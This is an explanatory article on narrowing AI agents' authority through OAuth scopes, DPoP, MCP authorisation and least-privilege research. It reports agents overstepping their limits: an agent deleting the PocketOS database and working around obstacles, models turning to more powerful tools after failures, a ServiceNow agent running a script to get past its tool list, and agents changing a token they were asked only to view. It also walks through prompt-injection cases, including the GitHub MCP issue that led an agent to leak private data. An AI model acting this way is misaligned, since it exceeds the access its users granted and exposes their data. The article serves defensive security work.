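Even a token limited to one operation on one account does not restrict the details of each request. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request into an operator, such as a bank transfer, and its operands, such as the amount and the recipient. An ordinary OAuth scope covers only the operator. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers, and she has to agree or give up on the task. The bank never learns the amount or recipient she had in mind, or that she wanted only one transfer, so the token also authorises a larger payment to a stranger.

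The researchers simulated requests that kept the operator but changed the operands, for example by redirecting a payment. All of them passed a scope-based check, which was inevitable because such a check doesn't examine the operands. The result illustrates the gap but doesn't measure how often agents send altered requests.

A bank could define narrower scopes, such as one for transfers of up to $500, but the number of scopes grows quickly. If a customer has 50 payees and the bank wants ten amount bands for each, it needs 500 scopes, or 1,000 if she can pay from either of two accounts. Some values also don't exist when the user gives approval. Sharma and colleagues give the example of transferring a quarter of a Citi balance to Chase, where the amount depends on the balance Citi reports during the task.

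They conclude that the problem is structural and that no refinement of scopes will solve it. This is right for tasks that depend on exact values, but it understates what a crude limit can do. As they point out, a $500 cap would still let the agent pay $499 when the user said $100. But it would also stop a hijacked agent from sending $20,000 in one transfer, and combined with a limit on the number of transfers, it would limit the total loss. For some operations, the details hardly matter. A bookkeeping program that is allowed to fetch exchange rates can do little harm by requesting the wrong currency.

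In the invoice task, this gap is what lets a hijacked assistant add a stranger as a guest to the calendar event.

### Adding the particulars to the request

OAuth has an extension for particulars called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023 as RFC 9396. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet standards appear.) A program that uses it can attach a structured description of what it wants to do, along these lines:

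```
{
  "type": "payment",
  "actions": ["transfer"],
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "100.00" },
  "recipient": "Bob, account 5512"
}
```

The bank shows these details on its consent page. If the user approves, the bank issues a token tied to them. When the transfer request arrives, the bank checks it against the approved details and can refuse a transfer of $101, or one of $100 to anybody else.

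The service does most of the extra work. The standard defines a few common fields, such as the type of request and the permitted actions, and leaves each service or industry to define the rest. The service must also explain the details in plain words on a consent page and check them on every request. A bank also has to record that the transfer has gone through, or an agent could pay Bob twice with the same token before the token expires.

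The extension also gives the user more to do. A program can put several payments into one request, but only if it knows all the values at the start. An agent often learns a value halfway through a task and has to come back for another approval. Sharma and colleagues argue that with Rich Authorization Requests, users therefore end up having to confirm every step, which they soon do without reading. (Their own proposal, PAuth, has each service work out the permitted request from the user's task.) The objection is much weaker for a single payment of a known amount, where a careful user would want to see one prompt showing the amount and the payee.

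### Binding a token to its holder

The `cnf` line in the mail token comes from a different extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, published as RFC 9449 in 2023. It turns a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy, into one that works only together with a secret key:

1. The program creates a secret key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it proves to the authorisation server (the server that issues tokens) that it holds the secret one.
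2. The authorisation server issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
3. With each request, the program sends the token and a short signed proof. The proof states the type of request, the web address, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. It refuses a proof that is too old or that the program made for a different address.

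A thief who copies a DPoP-bound token from a log can't produce the proof needed to use it. But DPoP doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the host signs whatever request the model produces. A device-bound session has the same weakness.

DPoP's protection also depends on where the program keeps its key. A token left in an unrelated file, like the one at PocketOS, would be useless to an agent without the key. But an agent with a shell could also read a key stored in the next file, and could then use both or pass them on. To prevent this, the host has to keep the key where the agent's commands cannot reach it.

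### Acting on a user's behalf

Agents often reach a service through another program, which then needs its own access. Suppose an agent asks a travel company's server to suggest flights, and the server needs to read the user's calendar. If the server reused the token it received from the agent, the calendar service would have to accept a token meant for the travel company, and it couldn't identify which of the two programs sent the request.

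Token exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, is a cleaner method. The travel server sends the token it received to the authorisation server, usually with proof of its own identity, and specifies the service and scope it needs. The authorisation server applies its rules and returns a new token, which might only allow reading calendar entries. The new token can identify the user as the account holder and the travel server as the party acting for her.

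South calls this delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the agent from the user. The white paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegation because impersonation leaves nobody clearly accountable. Delegation alone doesn't narrow access, though, because the authorisation server may give the new token the same scope as the old one.

### The current rules of the Model Context Protocol

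Many agents use these standards through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its main programming toolkits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. In the protocol's terms, a server offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox, and a client is the part of the host that connects to the server. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap schedules the next release for 30 March 2027.

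The access rules are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). They build on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that is still a draft. A client that connects to a server for the first time goes through these steps:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client finds out which authorisation server issues tokens for this MCP server.
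3. It opens that authorisation server's page in the user's browser, with a request that names the MCP server and the scopes.
4. The user approves, and the client obtains a token.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was issued for it.

The Model Context Protocol's rules are strictest about which service accepts a token. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens meant for other servers. A server also may not pass a client's token on to the services behind it, a practice known as token passthrough. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that passthrough would let an attacker who compromised one service use the same token at others, and would make logs show the wrong source for a request. The protocol cannot ensure these protections on its own, because a token is bound to its intended service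 only if the authorisation server supports the feature, as the security considerations of the Model Context Protocol (2026) note.

The rules do less to keep scopes small. When a server refuses the first request without listing any scopes, the client asks for every scope the server publishes. *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough about each service to choose, and that the authorisation server and the user can decide during consent. Yet the same document describes an attack in which a server publishes all its scopes, a client requests them all, and someone who steals the token can use every one.

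The two passages are consistent only if servers publish a short list of basic scopes, as intended under the rules. If a server publishes a long list, the user's judgement at the consent page may be the only limit on the token's scope, and the evidence on permission prompts gives little reason to rely on that judgement.

A token can also grow during use. When a client attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error that lists what is missing. The client should then ask the user to approve a new token covering both the missing scopes and those it requested before. Suppose an MCP server offers both mail and calendar tools:

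| Request from the user | Scope the server asks for | Scopes on the new token |
|---|---|---|
| Find an invoice | `mail.read` | `mail.read` |
| Put the due date in the calendar | `calendar.write` | `mail.read`, `calendar.write` |
| Tell the supplier that payment is on its way | `mail.send` | `mail.read`, `calendar.write`, `mail.send` |

If the user asks for another invoice a week later, the assistant may still be able to send mail, although this task doesn't require it. The draft of the Model Context Protocol's next version keeps the same procedure, which has no step for giving a scope back. Adding scopes together is practical because a client that dropped the old ones would have to ask for them again whenever it switched tasks. Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions instead favours a minimal baseline role, with extra access granted for a limited time and removed automatically when the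 work is done.

Most of the July changes to authorisation deal with credentials that reach the wrong party. A client may use many authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could try to trick the client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The client must now check the issuer's name, if the response includes one, before it redeems a code. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a client also may not take the credentials that identify it to one authorisation server and reuse them with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements of this general kind and observes that none introduces a fundamentally new authorisation concept. They make credentials less likely to be stolen or misdirected, but they don't change how much a token authorises once it reaches the right client.

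Two other changes in the release could help control particular tools and how they are used. Requests sent over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, the part of a message that network equipment reads first, and servers can have some of the tool's arguments included there too. A company could therefore block a tool, or certain uses of it, at a checkpoint between the agent and the server. A server can also interrupt a call to request more information. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, says in the release announcement that its tools will be able to prompt the user to confirm a query that would delete data. Both measures work only if someone writes the check, because the protocol leaves the policy to the operator.

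Many MCP servers don't follow the protocol's authorisation rules, which are optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the user has stored on the machine. Such a server can do whatever the stored key allows. DPoP and token exchange are also not yet settled parts of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap announcement lists finishing the DPoP specification as current work, along with a standard way for agents to act for absent users and to pass narrower authority to other agents.

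### Reading with one token and publishing with another

Two tokens can be dangerous together even if each is well chosen. Suppose an agent has one token that can only read a company's private documents and another that can only post on its public support forum. Someone who reviewed the tokens separately would note that the first can't publish anything and the second can't read anything secret. But an agent with both can read a private document and post it on the forum, and each token allows the request it's used for.

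Together, the two tokens permit only what each permits separately, reading documents and posting messages, so a list of the agent's operations doesn't reveal the problem. The danger comes from the model, which carries text from one operation to the other just as a browser agent carries it between sites.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named this danger the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. It arises when one agent combines three abilities: reading private data, reading content that an attacker may have written, and sending information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that content and get the agent to send them the private data. If any of the three abilities is missing, this kind of theft doesn't work.

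In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published a demonstration on GitHub's own MCP server that combined all three. The user had a public repository and some private ones, and her agent's token gave it access to all of them. Anyone can open an issue (a report or request) in a public repository. The attacker opened one and asked in it for more information about the project's author, including the other repositories she worked on. When the user told her agent to look at the issues in the public repository, it read the attacker's text and opened the private repositories. It then proposed a change to the public repository, where anyone could read it, that contained what it had found, including personal details such as her salary.

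Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no bug for GitHub to patch. Each tool worked as intended, and the token allowed every request. The company recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session, which would have kept the private repositories out of reach while the agent was reading public issues. GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode, in which the server withholds text in public repositories written by people who don't have permission to change the code. This removes much of the hostile content but leaves the other two abilities in place. It would also hide genuine bug reports written by outsiders, which an agent that handles issues may need to read.

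A narrower token that covered only the public repository would also have stopped this attack. If the same access had been split between two tokens, one for reading the private repositories and another for proposing changes to the public one, the agent could still have taken the same steps.

The invoice assistant also has all three abilities, even though it has only two tokens with modest permissions. Its mail token gives it access to private data and exposes it to hostile content in the same mailbox, and its calendar token lets it send information out by inviting a guest. The trifecta is a good test for theft, but it doesn't cover every kind of harm. The deletion at PocketOS involved no attacker, and an attacker who wants to destroy data needs only an agent that reads his text and can delete things, even if it can't send anything out.

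The number of routes an agent has for carrying information between services grows faster than the number of services. Microsoft's guidance describes an agent that can use email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, where each connection looks low-risk on its own. If the agent can read from and write to all four, it has 12 such routes (four sources with three destinations each), and a fifth service brings the total to 20.

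The host is in the best position to check these combinations, because it holds all the tokens and passes all the text. The document service and the forum have no information about each other's tokens. The user approves the connections one at a time, usually on different days, and no consent page shows her what they allow together. Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents and identify limits on combined access, which they call aggregation bounds, as one of the main unresolved gaps. A host could refuse to post anything once the agent has read private data, but that would also prevent much ordinary work, including the invoice task.

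### How broad real grants are

All of this assumes the service offers narrow tokens and people use them. Railway still had no read-only token for agents months after the deletion at PocketOS, and other services issue keys that can do anything the account holder can. A program using such a key has at least as much access as an agent in a signed-in browser on the same site, and the key may last much longer than the browser session.

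The protocol's maintainers acknowledge the problem in their roadmap, where they write that existing MCP servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". Astrix Security, which sells tools for managing such credentials, surveyed more than 5,000 open-source MCP servers in 2025. It found that about half relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and fewer than one in ten used OAuth. A fixed key can still have narrow permissions, so these figures are better evidence of how long the access lasts than of how broad it is.

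*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt et al., 2011) measured excess permissions more directly, by comparing the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with those their code could use. About a third of the apps requested more than they needed. The paper found signs that developers were trying to request as little as possible but sometimes failed because the documentation was poor. The study is old, but a phone app's needs are fixed in its code, which makes them easier to work out than an agent's. If developers still requested too much for a third of apps, the permissions granted to agents are unlikely to be tighter.

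Grants also widen after someone has chosen them carefully. In an example from Microsoft, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first job is only to find faults. The team then wants the agent to repair the faults too, which requires permission to make changes. Instead of designing a new role, the team grants something broader than it intended and seldom reviews it. Microsoft presents this as a common pattern but gives no figures for how often it happens.

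Service designers are partly responsible for credentials that allow more than an agent needs. *Security Best Practices* lists several common mistakes, including scopes named `*` or `full-access` and bundles of unrelated permissions meant to spare the user later prompts. If a service offers only such broad scopes, a developer can't request a narrower one for her agent. She can put a program between the agent and the service to hold the broad key and forward only certain requests, but she then has to write and protect that program herself.

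## Finding the smallest grant that is enough for a task

When a service offers several scopes, choosing the ones a task needs can be as simple as listing the task's operations and finding the scopes that cover them with the least extra access. But for some tasks, two different grants are both as small as possible.

### Sufficient and minimal grants

A grant is sufficient if its footprint includes every operation in the task. It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that lies entirely within its own and leaves something out. In symbols, let T be the operations in the task and F(G) the footprint of a grant G. Then G is sufficient when

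T ⊆ F(G)

and minimal when, in addition, no sufficient grant H has F(H) ⊊ F(G). The first symbol means "is contained in" and the second means "is contained in, and smaller than". A minimal grant may still allow operations that the task doesn't need, if no available scope leaves them out.

The invoice task needs three operations: searching mail, reading mail and creating an event. Suppose one company runs both the mail and the calendar, and offers these scopes:

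| Scope | Operations it allows |
|---|---|
| `mail.read` | Search mail, read mail, view mail settings |
| `mail.full` | Search mail, read mail, view mail settings, send mail, delete mail |
| `calendar.write` | View events, create events, change events |
| `assistant` | Search mail, read mail, create events, read files |

If we leave out `assistant` for now, the agent needs `calendar.write` to create the event and either `mail.read` or `mail.full` to search and read mail. Combining `calendar.write` with `mail.read` allows six operations. Combining it with `mail.full` allows eight, because the agent can also send and delete mail. The only minimal grant is therefore `calendar.write` with `mail.read`.

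The `assistant` scope is also sufficient by itself. It allows only four operations, but one of them is reading files, which the six-operation grant doesn't allow. The six-operation grant lets the agent change events, which `assistant` doesn't. Neither grant allows everything the other does, so both are minimal. A user with sensitive files might prefer the six-operation grant, and one who worries about her calendar might prefer `assistant`.

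Footprints leave out any further credentials the agent could find, so even a minimal grant may give it a large effective authority.

### How often there is no single smallest grant

Microsoft and Google publish tables of which permissions authorise which operations. Xu (2026) used these tables in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* to find the minimal grants for thousands of tasks. Microsoft's table covers Graph, its API for an organisation's mail, files, user accounts and much else. Google's covers 23,852 operations across 517 APIs.

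Depending on the type of authorisation, between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of the Graph tasks had several minimal grants that could not be ranked by footprint. The 33.3 per cent figure is the least certain because it rests on only 24 tasks. On Google, the share was 3.2 per cent of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes this lower share to Google's finer scopes.

Xu generated these tasks from the tables by grouping operations on the same kind of resource, and did not observe them in use. The percentages therefore describe how the two companies divide their permissions. They don't show how often a working agent would face such a choice, which depends on what people ask it to do.

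One of the Google tasks is reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large amounts of data. Two grants are minimal:

| Scope | Methods | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The `bigquery` scope reaches fewer methods, but about half of them can change data or settings. Google's read-only scope reaches almost twice as many methods. Xu counts 61 of these as making changes, but some may only read, because Xu identifies changes mainly from the type of web request. A company worried about leaks might choose `bigquery`, and one worried about damage might choose the read-only scope.

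Many of the other choices are easier. Xu scored each grant on four measures of risk: how many operations it allows, how many of them change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative operations. In 28.7 per cent of the Google pairs, and in 15.7 and 23.4 per cent of the pairs in Graph's two main types of authorisation, one grant was smaller on one measure but larger on another. In nearly all the other pairs, one grant was smaller on at least one measure and no larger on the rest, which is a good reason to choose it even though its footprint isn't contained in the other's.

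Two minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. An agent can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or with one that allows 265. Microsoft gives each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often don't help in choosing between grants. For one task, Microsoft gives level 4 both to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses at which Graph offers its operations) and to one that reaches 355.

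A service can remove such a tie by adding a scope that covers only what the competing grants share. In the invoice example, a scope for searching mail, reading mail and creating events would be smaller than either minimal grant.

Xu also tested whether an agent ends up with more access than it needs if it requests scopes one step at a time, as the Model Context Protocol recommends. In 23,448 simulated workflows on Google's APIs, choosing the narrowest scope at each step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8 per cent of the time. Requesting scopes gradually therefore adds little unnecessary access within a task, at least for Google's APIs. The accumulation described earlier happens when the agent keeps those scopes for the next task.

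### A developer who chooses in advance

Developers often choose an agent's permissions before a user has asked for anything. They have to allow for every task the agent might do, so the grant is usually larger than any one task needs. It can also be larger than what all the agent's tools combined require.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. Six requested more permissions than their tools needed. For example, the permissions for ChatGPT's Gmail connector covered 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and those for its Google Calendar connector covered 12 instead of 5. ChatGPT described both connectors as read-only, but the permissions also allowed changing and deleting messages and events. The companies may have changed their connectors since the study came out in December 2025.

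The same problem occurs in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills and found that 6,590 of them, a little under 10 per cent, were over-privileged.

A developer can test a grant by removing one permission and running the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this for the project rule files that coding agents read. If the results pass the same tests with and without a permission, the task didn't need it, and the rule file that asked for it may be malicious. This method only covers tasks that someone has thought to test, and it can't show whether a narrower permission would have worked.

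### A classifier that reads the task

A second approach is to predict which permissions a request needs after it arrives. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task's label lists which of 15 permissions it requires, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

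Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. For each permission, the model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the task needs it. The system grants the permission if the confidence passes 0.7 for the riskiest permissions, 0.5 for the middle group or 0.3 for the safest. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, also judged which permissions each task needed, after seeing six examples.

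| Classifier | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Raising the thresholds reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a company could use the system to block actions only if the system denied needed permissions in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and had a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tried.

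The unneeded permissions were few, though. Noyan gives each permission one to three points for risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15. RoBERTa-large's unneeded permissions averaged 0.63 points per task. At slightly higher thresholds, the classifier and a fixed limit for each department together removed 84.4 per cent of the 31 points, while the department limits alone removed 27.9 per cent. This measure overstates how well strict systems perform because it also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent.

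Some of the errors came from the list of permissions rather than the classifier. One permission, `database_read`, accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants. It covers both harmless and confidential data, so even a perfect classifier could not grant access to one without the other.

The classifier decides before the agent opens any messages or pages, so hostile text in them can't influence the decision. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that similarly sets an upper limit on a coding agent's authority before the model has access to any of the project's files. The protection fails if the hostile text is in the request itself, such as in an email the user pasted in. Noyan accepts that the classifier would then grant too much access.

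### A solver over the scope tables

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, calculates the grant instead of predicting it. It works from the agent's plan:

1. MiniScope reads each service's documentation to find which scopes authorise each method.
2. The agent submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to call.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises.
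4. If the set includes new scopes, the user can allow them once, for this session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes before adding the real credential, which the agent never holds.

The third step is a standard kind of optimisation problem called an integer linear program. Let xₛ be 1 if the solver chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

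Σ cost(s) · xₛ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope authorises each call.

Zhu and colleagues used artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, to compare the solver with language models given the same plan and tables. The three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the solver's answer for 70 to 83 per cent of the requests, and two open models did so for 20 to 34 per cent. The commercial models mostly erred by choosing too much access, though GPT-5's grants allowed only 3 to 12 per cent more methods on average. The models did worst when scopes overlapped heavily, as in Google Calendar, and when a task involved several services.

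The solver always returns an answer, but the rule it uses to choose among minimal grants hides the alternatives. In the BigQuery example, a rule that counts methods would select the scope with 286 methods, including 144 that change something, and nobody would see that a mostly read-only alternative existed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, but people who already approve prompts without reading them may not study a longer one.

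The cost rule can also miss a minimal grant. Suppose a task needs operations 1 and 4, and a service offers three scopes, covering operations 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and 1 to 5. The first two scopes together allow only four operations, but the rule counts operations 2 and 3 twice, for a total of six. It therefore selects the third scope, which has a total of five but also allows operation 5. Developers can replace the cost rule, so this is a weakness of the current version, not of solvers in general.

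A more basic limit is that the agent writes the plan. If a hostile email gets the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the solver finds the smallest grant that includes deleting. The user sees a request for permission to delete mail and has to notice that she never asked for mail to be deleted. MiniScope also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a scope that the user already approved.

### Permissions derived from the user's words

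PAuth, the proposal by Sharma and colleagues, does without scopes. Each service works out from the user's request which exact calls to expect, including the values in them. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. The model has no access to the web or to other outside data, so an attacker can't reach it that way.
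3. Ordinary software extracts the call that the bank should expect and the calculation behind each value. The researchers call this a slice. Chase's slice is a payment to the Citi card of the balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signed record of where the figure came from, which the agent can't alter.
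5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

If the agent asks Chase to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user whether she wants that payment.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth stopped all 634 calls to ask the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks finished without a question. The other 29 left something out, such as the time of a reminder, or told the agent to look for details in a file. After the researchers rewrote some of the tasks to include every detail, all 100 finished without a question.

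If the slice is correct, the software should block any call outside it, because it compares exact values. The uncertain step is translating a request from ordinary language into a slice. Four models correctly translated every task they received, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were favourable because most were unambiguous and self-contained. Surapani and colleagues point out that requests can be ambiguous, and that someone who manipulates a request may obtain a broader slice than the user intended.

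The invoice task would be one of the difficult ones, because a model has to find the due date in the text of a message. PAuth treats anything a model produces from such text as a value that no slice can predict, so the calendar service would have to ask the user to confirm the date. This is useful here because she can check the date against the invoice. Alternatively, the agent could read the invoice first and put the date into the request before she signs it. She would then have to check the request, since the message's author could have influenced it.

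PAuth also requires each service to run a language model on every request, which cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the experiment. Each service also sees the full text of the user's request. For example, Chase would learn that the user is paying a quarter of her balance, whereas today it would see only a $300 payment.

### What models choose when they can choose

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job, and its model decides how much of the agent's authority to use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, and any one of them could complete it. Six of the models each used a more powerful tool in over 30 per cent of the tasks before trying all three ordinary ones.

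That result comes from a setting in which the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call would have worked. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the start in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 more after two had failed. Two small open models had the highest rates, at 64.9 and 55.9 per cent, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10 per cent. Many models turn to broader tools when narrower ones fail.

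Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels giving the tools' response times had no such effect. On most models, though, the agent still used a powerful tool once it had tried all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

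Models do better when the choice is explicit. Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1 per cent, another grant on the list matched or beat their choice on all four measures of risk. Nearly all of these choices were minimal, so they would pass a test that checks only whether a grant is minimal.

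In these lists, the models saw only the permissions' names. In a related test where every option was minimal, Xu told them how many operations each option allowed, and they chose the one with the fewest 79.9 per cent of the time, up from 54.6 per cent. A developer could supply this number from the same published tables. The models chose from ready-made lists, so the tests don't measure how often an agent that writes its own request would ask for too much.

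### When the grant is too narrow

A grant that is too broad usually causes no trouble until something goes wrong, while one that is too narrow stops the work at once. At RoBERTa-large's error rate in Noyan's test, an agent doing 20 tasks a day would lack a needed permission in about four of them. Each time, the task would fail or the agent would have to ask someone for more access.

Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions can also block harmless work. To prevent leaks, Noyan tried a rule that removed an agent's ability to make web requests if it could also read uploaded files. Without the classifier to narrow permissions first, every agent in the data department could do both, so the rule blocked 28 of the department's 90 tasks, although none of the 28 involved an uploaded file. Blocking web requests only after the agent had read an uploaded file would have avoided this, but Noyan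 has not tested that version.

Repeated access requests push people to approve more than the task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant whose first job, summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository, needs two read-only tools. The next job is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. An owner tired of these requests can issue an older type of token that gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository she can open.

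One proposal is to start the agent with a small set of permissions and let it borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by the owner. Borrowing would use up a budget, and more powerful permissions and repeated requests would use up more of it. If the agent kept needing the same permission for legitimate work, the system would suggest that the owner add it to the basic set. This would deal with both the interruptions and the leftover access, but nobody has tested it yet.

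An agent that runs into an obstacle may also look for a way around it, as the one at PocketOS did. So a narrow grant protects the user only if the agent can't reach a broader credential when the narrow one fails.

Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least-privilege systems should count wrongly denied requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. The balance between these can differ between permissions. Noyan's confidence thresholds are higher for riskier permissions, and an owner could do something similar by hand, granting an assistant the calendar access it uses every day but requiring it to ask before each deletion.

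## The interface and the authority are separate choices

The question of whether an agent should use a browser or an API usually combines two questions. One is how the agent acts, either by clicking and typing on web pages or by sending requests directly to the service. The other is how much authority it has, whether it can do everything a signed-in user can or only a few operations. Browser access often comes with broad authority and API access with narrow authority, but either interface can be used with broad or narrow authority.

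*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison from Microsoft, treats the choice of interface and the choice of authority as one. It describes API agents as easier to secure because a service can control access to each operation separately, and agents that use a graphical interface (GUI) as riskier because they have broad access to whatever is on the screen. This is a fair description of the most common setups, but it doesn't fit PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database through an API, using a token that covered the whole account.

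### The four combinations

An agent in the user's own browser, such as Claude for Chrome, works through web pages and has the full authority of her signed-in sessions. The invoice assistant calls APIs directly and has only the authority its two tokens grant, one for reading mail and the other for calendar events.

A browser can also have limited authority if it is signed in to a restricted account. For example, an agent signed in to Railway as a member restricted to certain projects uses the same pages as everyone else but can open only those projects.

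The remaining combination is direct calls with the user's full session. Most websites have internal APIs, which their own pages use to fetch and change data. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Mac Gregor Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that lets agents use them. Unbrowse records the requests that a site's pages send during ordinary browsing and works out what each one does. It publishes these descriptions in a shared index and stores the captured sign-in credentials in encrypted form on the user's computer. The next time an agent needs the same information, Unbrowse sends the request itself, with the user's credentials and without opening a page.

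On 94 websites, Unbrowse took an average of 0.95 seconds to retrieve information when it already had the request stored, compared with 3.4 seconds for an automated browser. The first visit to a new site took 12.4 seconds on average in a smaller test. Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse. The example test tasks, such as looking up the weather or an encyclopedia article, need no sign-in, so the figures don't show how well the method works inside someone's account, where sessions expire and some sites block requests that don't come from a browser.

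Direct calls do not narrow the session, because the user's cookie grants the same access whichever program sends it. Copying the cookie also creates a second place from which someone could steal it. A malicious contributor could also publish a shared description that sends requests to a phishing address. Tham and colleagues check descriptions before publishing them but acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could pass the check and redirect the requests later.

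### An API key with full rights

An API key with full rights gives an agent about as much authority as a signed-in session. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) scored the APIs of 30 software products and found this problem in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Blender's API covers nearly every feature but has no scoped credentials, so any program with access to the API can use all of it.

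Giving an agent a short list of tools may not limit what it can do. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, which large organisations use to manage IT support. One agent could use only 83 ready-made tools. On 12 tasks, it needed data that none of the tools returned, so it used one to create a script on ServiceNow's server and ran it. The script had all the privileges of the agent's credential.

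A fixed list of tools can limit an agent only if the agent can't obtain the credential itself and no tool on the list lets it run code or send arbitrary requests. Bechard and colleagues conclude that it is better to limit the credential. They argue that restricting which commands an agent may type achieves little, because one permitted command for sending web requests gives access to the whole API. They recommend accounts with a limited role, and read-only credentials for agents that only look things up.

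One of their tasks on GitLab shows how a read-only credential could help. The user asked only to see the token for a private news feed, but agents using three of the four models tried to replace it, which would have broken any program still using the old token. Such mistakes were rare. On tasks that asked only for information, agents that called APIs from a terminal tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs. A read-only credential would have stopped these attempts even if the agent didn't recognise its mistake.

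### The invoice task in each arrangement

Applying each arrangement to the invoice task requires some assumptions about the user's accounts:

- She is signed in to six sites: mail, calendar, bank, payroll, a shop and file storage.
- Her mail session allows seven operations: searching, reading, viewing settings, sending, deleting, forwarding all new mail to another address, and approving other applications.
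- Her calendar session allows five: viewing, creating, changing and deleting events, and sharing the calendar. Each of the other four sites also allows five, for a total of 32.
- The restricted account has its own mailbox, which receives only this supplier's invoices. It can do everything on one of her calendars except share it.
- The scoped tokens are `mail.read` and `calendar.write` from the earlier example, which allow three operations each.
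- The copied cookies and the full API key cover all of her mail and calendar.
- No site asks for further proof of identity, and the counts leave out any credentials the agent might find.

| Arrangement | Sites | Operations | Worst single outcome | Do the services' logs show the agent? | How she withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
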